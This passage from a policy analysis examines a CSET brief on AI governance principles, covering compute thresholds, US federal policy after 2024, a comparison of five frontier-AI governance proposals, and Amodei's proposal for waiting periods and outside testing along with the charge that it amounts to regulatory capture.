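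Corrigan and Daniels think the ruling may make existing powers more attractive, because agencies would not have to spend scarce resources on new procedures that companies could challenge. This argument holds when an agency enforces an existing rule. It is less convincing for the changes the aviation study recommends, since a company could also challenge new FAA standards for AI software.

The consulting firm Eurasia Group rejected this approach in *5 Principles for AI Governance* (2023), arguing that attempts to "shoehorn AI into existing governance frameworks will fail" because traditional institutions are too slow and a single gap could let a dangerous system through. The firm wanted governments to act before risks materialize and to cover the whole supply chain in every country. It gave no example of an existing regulator failing to handle AI. It agreed with Daniels and Murdick on some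 points, including flexible rules and specialized tools for each risk. Its better argument is about gaps between sector regulators, each of which sees only part of what a general-purpose model does.

ICLE defends existing law partly because it wants the government to wait before writing rules specific to AI. Its argument relies on option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. A 2004 law delayed regulation of space tourism in this way. The FAA kept its power to license launches and investigate accidents, but Congress barred it from setting safety rules for human spaceflight until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Companies had to warn passengers of the risks and get their consent.

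Waiting works best when the harm stays small and officials can correct it later. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that some AI failures could spread like a pandemic, leaving regulators without good information until it is too late to act. A flaw in one widely used model can affect every product built on it, including products whose users never agreed to the risk. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for a narrow AI tool than for a general-purpose model.

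ICLE's evidence also complicates the claim that using existing powers is faster. In January 2018, General Motors asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to exempt a self-driving car from standards written for human drivers. The agency took 15 months to ask for public comment, and GM withdrew the request in 2020, before the agency had made a decision. Corrigan and Daniels could fairly reply that a new agency would take years to set up, but an existing agency may still lack the staff or procedures to use its legal powers quickly.

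### Keeping rules adaptable

Daniels and Murdick use the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the institute reviews regularly, as their model of an adaptable policy. The framework is easy to revise partly because it is voluntary. Kolt and colleagues compare it with binding measures. President Trump could revoke his predecessor's executive order at once. The EU's AI Act is hard to amend as a whole, but it lets officials change certain provisions. None of these measures specifies what information should prompt a change.

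Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that. Some of those models advanced the frontier. A rule that relied only on a fixed 10^26 threshold would miss most of the year's Claude models, though it might still catch the largest. One commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic's biggest models exceeded the threshold.

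This fits Daniels and Murdick's warning that progress may come to need less computing power, although the brief does not discuss this threshold. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities.

Better data may matter more than better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or roughly 1.9-fold a year.

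Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today. If training efficiency improves 1.9-fold a year, the capability would take about 5.3 × 10^25 operations next year and 10^25 after about three and a half years. If efficiency triples every year, the number of operations needed would fall to 10^25 in just over two years. These figures are only illustrative, because Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than the 10^26 threshold.

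Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's frontier AI law. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the higher threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Based on the figures above, the lower threshold would also become outdated within a few years, so regulators would need a schedule for revising it or a second test based on what models can do.

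The brief's warning needs a qualification, because an AI company can still use an enormous amount of computing power even though a single training run may use less than outsiders expect. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A rule based on a developer's total computing budget would cover Anthropic however small each training run became. It would miss a small company that trained a capable model on a small budget, so regulators would still have to test the models.

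## How the brief was received and what US policy did next

Daniels and Murdick wrote for American officials, but the clearest outside use of their brief is in a report for a Japanese government agency. Other citations are hard to find. Federal policy since July 2024 has matched some of the brief's advice and gone against other parts. No public evidence shows that officials took the ideas from Daniels and Murdick.

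### Who cited it

The firm Next Peak wrote *AI Election Risks and US AI Governance Measures* (2024) for Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, which houses the country's AI Safety Institute. The report summarizes the CSET brief in about four pages, alongside a policy brief from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a World Economic Forum framework for generative AI. Next Peak said it adapted the main points of all three into its own criteria for judging AI policy.

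One of the nine criteria is adaptability, meaning that officials should periodically reassess risks and update their rules, as in the brief's third principle. The criteria leave out most of the brief's other advice, including incident reporting and AI literacy. Next Peak might have included adaptability even without the brief, since at least two of the ten experts it interviewed also asked for flexible rules.

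Next Peak then applied the criteria to four American measures. The AI Risk Management Framework, which Daniels and Murdick present as a model of adaptable policy, did best, with strong marks on eight of the nine criteria. Executive Order 14110 also did well on the group of criteria that includes adaptability. But IPA supports its rating for adaptability by listing subjects the order covered, such as privacy and competition, and doesn't cite any procedure for revising the order. President Trump revoked the order the following month.

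In one interview, the head of a security consulting firm recalled the Orange Book, an early computer security framework that the field eventually threw out, and wanted governments to be as willing to drop AI frameworks that fail. The executive was talking about AI frameworks in general, not the brief, but the Orange Book is a precedent for Daniels and Murdick's view that early rules will need redoing. It doesn't show that writing the first framework made later ones better.

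Two online libraries in the United States list the brief, but neither assesses its advice. Digital Government Hub files it under reducing harm and bias and repeats its three principles. GovWhitePapers lists it under a slightly different title, *Enabling Principles for Artificial Intelligence Governance*, with a few lines from the introduction.

*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025), a long Harvard Kennedy School paper on American AI policy, cites a CSET paper from 2020 but nothing by Daniels or Murdick, though it would have been a natural place to cite the brief. The researchers interviewed 25 members of Congress, staff and fellows, along with 24 people from the AI industry. The missing citation is weak evidence that the brief went unread, because officials and their staff often use a policy brief without citing it.

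CSET has promoted the brief's ideas itself. When it announced a Fortune article by Daniels and Murdick, it presented the article as building on the brief. It later published a guide that collects more than 1,200 resources to help organizations turn high-level principles into daily practice. The guide is for people managing AI inside an organization, so it does not give regulators the implementation instructions that the brief lacks.

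### Policies that resemble the advice

Congress had many opportunities to apply the brief's principles but passed almost no AI legislation. Carvão and colleagues examined 150 AI-related bills from the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025). Only 17 got out of committee, and none became law.

In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of federal actions meant to speed up AI development, build data centers and strengthen the country's position abroad. The plan matches the brief most closely on testing. It supports research on how to measure and evaluate AI models, the same kind of research Daniels and Murdick had asked for. It also gives CAISI, the federal testing center, the job of checking frontier models for national security risks.

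The plan also includes a form of horizon scanning, in which intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and CAISI would collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. This covers the risk of being surprised by China, but the monitoring center proposed in the brief would also have followed domestic research and looked for effects on society.

The plan resembles the brief less closely on the other recommendations. The plan makes AI skills a priority in education and job training, mainly so that workers can use the technology. Daniels and Murdick also wanted policymakers to learn how AI fails, so that they could regulate it. The plan would update the government's procedures for responding to cybersecurity incidents to include AI, and encourage companies to share information about vulnerabilities. That could help a security team contain an attack, but it would not produce the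 record of harms that the brief recommends, which would include biased decisions and accidents as well as hacking.

The brief and US policy differ most over existing law. The brief names the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) among the agencies whose powers may already cover AI. The White House ordered a review of FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to make sure they did not rest on legal theories that unduly burden AI innovation. An official who maps the statutes may therefore find authority that an agency has been told not to use.

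The White House also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The flexibility that Daniels and Murdick admired in the framework also let a new administration revise it for political reasons. The brief proposes no safeguard against this, such as requiring officials to publish the evidence behind a change.

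State law is another point of conflict. Daniels and Murdick thought the country's mix of state and federal rules could supply data and let governments try experimental approaches. Carvão and colleagues report that state legislators introduced 636 AI bills while the 150 federal ones were pending, and that dozens of the state bills became law. Under the Action Plan, however, agencies that award AI-related funding should consider whether a state's AI rules would interfere with the funding's purpose. A state that experimented with AI rules might therefore lose federal money.

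By late 2026, President Trump's public position had become harder to summarize. Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind "guardrails" on AI as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

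The first statement would fit the brief, since Daniels and Murdick warn against onerous rules and want the United States to stay ahead. The second is harder to reconcile with it, because they end by asking for innovation "under watchful supervision and in an atmosphere of accountability". Their mandatory reports and government testers would also need legal force, which can make even a light rule robust.

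### Whether the brief caused any of this

CSET could plausibly have influenced the Action Plan through the recommendations for the plan that it sent the administration in early 2025 (CSET, 2025). Several overlap with the brief, including lowering barriers for new AI companies and spending more on workforce training. CSET also asked the government to prioritize closing its information gap with frontier AI companies.

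Even if officials took up these points, it would be hard to credit the brief in particular. CSET based its submission on years of research in many areas, and Daniels and Murdick based the brief on much of the same work. The White House also received more than 10,000 public comments on the plan, and some other commenters probably asked for the same things.

The ideas were already circulating before July 2024. According to IPA, the MIT policy brief recommended in November 2023 that the agencies already responsible for a field apply its rules to AI once they had developed the expertise. Executive Order 14110 had also given federal agencies work on testing, and the Action Plan's support for testing may have continued that work under a new name.

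Carvão and colleagues share much of the brief's outlook without citing it, which shows how easily similar advice can arise separately. They propose rules that adapt as technology changes, a public-private partnership to set standards, a market of private auditors to check compliance, and measures against regulatory capture. A resemblance between the brief and a later policy is therefore poor evidence of influence. Better evidence would be an official's statement crediting the brief, or a draft that changed after a meeting with Daniels and Murdick, but neither has come to light.

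### Five proposals for frontier AI

The brief's advice applies to everything from hiring software to autopilots, while other proposals concentrate on frontier AI and name specific powers and duties. CSET compared five of those proposals in *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which Daniels gave feedback on.

Narayanan and colleagues do not pick a winner. They look for each proposal's assumptions, the conditions that have to be true for it to work, by asking three questions:

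1. Which risks are important to reduce, and who should have the main responsibility for overseeing frontier AI?
2. Who gets the tasks, and are they able to carry them out?
3. Would the proposed tools achieve the proposal's aims?

The five proposals date from 2023 and 2024 and come from different parts of the debate.

| Proposal | Main concern | Main overseer | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's approach to frontier risk | Catastrophic risks | The company | Internal risk tracking, outside testers, a safety board shared with Microsoft |
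| Zero Trust AI Governance, from three civil society groups | Consumer harm, discrimination and market power | Federal agencies | Existing law, bans on some uses, independent audits |
| Frontier AI Regulation, by 24 scholars | Severe risks to public safety | Government | Safety standards, disclosure, licenses for the riskiest models |
| California's SB-1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Mass casualties or damage of $500 million | State government | Safety plans, audits, a full shutdown capability, civil liability |
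| A framework from four senators | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | A new or existing federal body | Notice before training, cybersecurity standards, tiered licenses |

All five assume that developers need safety standards or risk management frameworks, and that companies, users and the government need to share information. Four assume the government has enough skilled people for technical work such as setting standards. Four also rely on outside auditors who have the capacity and access to examine AI systems. Narayanan and colleagues doubt there are enough of either. They point to a worsening shortage of technical talent, and to auditors who lack independence or work from poorly designed standards.

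There is less agreement about which techniques work. Only two or three of the proposals depend on watermarking AI output, preventing the theft of models, tracing harms back to an AI system or monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power. The scholars and the senators would license some frontier models, while SB-1047 did not require a license. Only SB-1047 depended on a developer being able to shut a model down completely. OpenAI's proposal puts more of its safeguards at the point of release than during development. These differences don't always mean disagreement, since a proposal may leave out a technique that its authors would support.

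Narayanan and colleagues advise policymakers to work first on what several proposals need. For example, paying for better information sharing makes all five proposals easier to carry out and still lets a government choose among them later. This argument for starting early is more careful than the brief's muscle-memory argument because it assumes only that the same staff and reporting channels would be useful under several possible laws. It does not depend on lessons from hiring software carrying over to frontier models.

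The comparison supports the brief on skilled government staff, which four of the five proposals need, and to a lesser extent on incident reporting, which three need. But agreement among the proposals does not prove that either measure will reduce harm, and a different five might have agreed on something else. Narayanan and colleagues also left out when to govern, because the proposals rarely put their measures in order. Timing is central to Daniels and Murdick's case, but a legislator cannot use the comparison to decide whether practice on today's systems should come before rules for the most advanced ones.

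### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws for frontier AI developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models and submit to outside testing, with some evaluators working inside the labs. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause but would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

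Amodei's wait would apply to a company's internal use of a model, which existing federal policy mostly doesn't cover. Executive Order 14409 deals with government access before a release, but a company can use a model for its own research before anyone outside has access to it. The wait would give evaluators time to find problems before the model affected its successor.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable when the head of a leading company proposes the rules for its industry. A large company can pay for risk assessments and outside tests more easily than a new competitor can. Daniels and Murdick say Congress should welcome AI companies' advice and help with enforcement but remember that the companies "are not disinterested parties".

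Whether the plan would protect Anthropic from competition depends on its details. A rule that covered only the largest developers would spare most startups, and the 24 scholars suggested subsidies to help small organizations pay for licensing. The waiting period would probably hurt the leading company most, since it applies to much stronger models and rivals could use the time to catch up. Daniels and Murdick warn that leaving the testing to companies also risks capture.

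Amodei's supporters could accept most of the brief's first principle, because a government cannot block risky training without good tests and people who understand the results. They would probably object to relying on existing powers and correcting rules after they fail, because corrections would be little help after a catastrophe. The brief partly allows for their view, since Daniels and Murdick accept a government-led approach where lawmakers want to eliminate a risk.

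Critics who share Sacks's concern would welcome the brief's warnings about onerous rules and large companies using regulation to keep out rivals. They might also prefer existing agencies to a new licensing body. They would find it harder to accept mandatory reporting and the large government workforce that Daniels and Murdick think is needed to prevent regulatory capture.
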